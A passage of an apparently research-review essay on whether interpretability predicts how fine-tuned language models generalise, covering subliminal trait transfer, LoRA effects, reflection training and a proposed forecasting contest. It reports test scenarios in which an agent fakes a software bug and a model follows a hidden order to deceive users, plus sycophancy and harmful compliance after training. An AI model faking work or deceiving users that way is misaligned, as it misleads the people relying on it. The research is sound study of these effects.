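*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced this to a single direction, or vector, in the model's activations. The teacher's vector is its average activation with the instruction minus its average activation with a neutral one. The student's vector, the average change that fine-tuning made to its activations, pointed in a similar direction. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, the students picked up almost none of the preference.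 Their explanation is that adding an "owl" vector also slightly changes which numbers this particular model writes. The student can predict those numbers better by learning the same vector, which also gives it the preference for owls. A different model represents owls differently, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between models.

This account also helps predict which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues steered the untrained model with each teacher's vector and measured how often it then preferred that teacher's animal. This rate correlated with the preference that students acquired (correlation 0.75). Steering never worked for four of the animals, and students acquired none of those preferences. Anyone could make this measurement before training a student.

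A forecaster would also have to know how the student is trained and tested. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights fixed and learning a correction to add to them. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can use. Students picked up a preference for cats best at rank 8 and one for eagles best at rank 64, but picked up neither when all the weights were fine-tuned. The opening instruction mattered just as much. One student trained with an instruction that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals. With an instruction that correctly called it Qwen, the figure was 0.9%.

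Later in 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues described what they called "weird generalization". They fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by citing the electric telegraph as a recent invention. The persona explanation extends to this easily, because old bird names are common in old texts, so strengthening whatever represents "old text" lowers the training error. But if the model had learned only the bird names, we could just as easily have said that it had strengthened something specific to birds, so this kind of explanation doesn't predict which outcome will occur.

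### Training a model on reflections it never writes

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the J-space, the internal states that dispose a model to say particular words. It predicts that if a model also reasons with those states, changing what it would say if interrupted should change what it does without interruption.

To test this, Anthropic's researchers took ten thousand tasks, let Claude Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and stopped it at a random point. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and had the model write a reflection based on principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. They then trained the model to write the same reflection without the principles in the prompt. This method, called counterfactual reflection training, includes no examples of the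 better behaviour itself, and the researchers never asked for a reflection in the later tests.

In one test, the model has to summarise its progress after an agent has failed to find a software bug and faked one. In the other, it plays a professional whose instructions contain a hidden order to deceive the user. The researchers also removed the J-space directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" that had become more active after training. The table shows average scores, where 0 is honest and 1 is fully dishonest:

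| Test | Original model | After training | Original, directions removed | After training, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden order | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the faked-bug test, removing the directions nearly eliminated the improvement. The second result is less clear, because the removal also made the original model more deceptive. With the directions removed from both models, the trained model was still 0.25 points better than the original, compared with 0.33 before the removal, so most of its improvement doesn't depend on them.

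Unlike the persona explanation, the J-space explanation led to a new experiment and predicted the direction of its result. The better scores alone are weak evidence for it, since training on good text may improve behaviour for other reasons. For example, Wang and colleagues almost entirely reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code by training the model on a small amount of correct health advice. The removal experiment on faked bugs supports the J-space explanation more specifically.

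### When the inputs change

In "Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability", testingthewaters responds to the claim that neurons in language models are already readable, objecting that an interpretation may hold only for the texts researchers based it on and asking whether it would also hold for jailbreaks, gibberish, or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The essay proposes that an interpretation should let us predict the model's behaviour better than "just reading the prompt" does.

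In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), what one neuron seemed to respond to depended on the dataset used to examine it, even though the model stayed the same. The neuron first seemed to respond to the meanings of song titles, but it seemed to respond to something unrelated in sentences from Wikipedia and to a third thing in sentences from books.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) give a partial answer. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data perfectly: checking that there were as many opening as closing parentheses, and checking that they were properly nested. The rules give different answers for a string such as "))((", which has equal counts but is wrongly nested. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so their accuracy there could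 not be used to predict which rule each would follow on new ones. But some networks had attention heads that, on familiar strings, picked out the places where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones, and these networks usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings.

But the heads didn't always cause this behaviour. For one common type, overriding the attention pattern made networks follow the nesting rule *more* often on new strings. Overriding attention had almost no effect on familiar strings, and the size of that effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with its size on new ones. Intervening on a component with familiar inputs therefore revealed little about what it would do on unfamiliar ones, even though researchers usually treat such interventions as the best evidence that a network uses a state.

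Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) give the best defence of causal structure in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. One of their tasks asks Llama-3-8B whether an item's price lies between two limits. They first located the part of the activations that carries an intermediate result, such as whether the price is below the upper limit. For each new question, they copied that part of the activations into the model's runs on questions it had already answered correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as the rule requires. If the answers did, the researchers predicted that the model would get the new question right.

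They then changed the currency format, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The method gave a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 63% for the model's own confidence and 50% for guessing. It was the best method in eight of ten such changes across five tasks. It had no advantage on ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, where researchers know only a small part of the mechanism. The method also requires running the model on the new question first, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't forecast behaviour.

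### A fair test

Whoever claims that looking inside helps has to beat forecasts that don't use it, and some of these are good. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice. They found that the rate of bad behaviour on a new subject follows from the rate on the training subject:

Φ⁻¹(new rate) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(training-subject rate).

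Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions has a predicted position of 0.1 on the new subject, which is a rate of 54%. A line fitted to four models and applied to a fifth typically accounted for 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% in sycophantic ones. For unsafe answers, the line was less steep when only the last three layers were trained than when only the first three were, so knowing which layers changed can improve the forecast even without knowing what those layers represent.

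Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of forecasting how training one trait, such as cooperation, affects 23 others. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts, made without access to the results, had a correlation of about 0.35 with the actual effects. Assuming that a model would change as other models had under the same training gave a correlation of 0.71. Some of the effects would have been hard to guess. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

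*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair test so far. It trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a request if the risk is low and logging is on. A forecaster saw ten decisions and predicted others, with or without the output of one interpretability tool. When the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, methods that measure how strongly each part of the input affects the answer raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. However, the new cases were of the same kind as the ten examples, so *Pando* tests only in-distribution prediction.

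To test the harder claim, one group could fine-tune 60 models on narrow datasets, some of them harmless, and measure each model on its training subject. Two teams would then forecast how often each model will give harmful answers to several unfamiliar kinds of question, including the jailbreaks and invented patterns that testingthewaters suggests. Both teams would get the datasets, the measurements and the results of earlier experiments, but only one would be allowed to look at weights and activations. That team would have to choose its features and thresholds beforehand, using other models. Both teams would publish their forecasts before anyone asks the models the new questions.

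The score is the average squared error. If a model's true rate is 30%, forecasts of 20% and 27% have squared errors of 100 and 9. The 60 models should include pairs that behave alike on familiar questions but might differ on new ones, like the parenthesis networks, because behaviour alone can't distinguish them. *Position* (2026) adds that the questions should preserve the mechanism researchers think they have found and break the shortcuts that could imitate it. If the team with internal access wins only on questions similar to those it used to choose its features, testingthewaters is right about how widely interpretations apply. If it also wins on unfamiliar kinds of question, its features contain information about generalisation that behaviour had not yet revealed.
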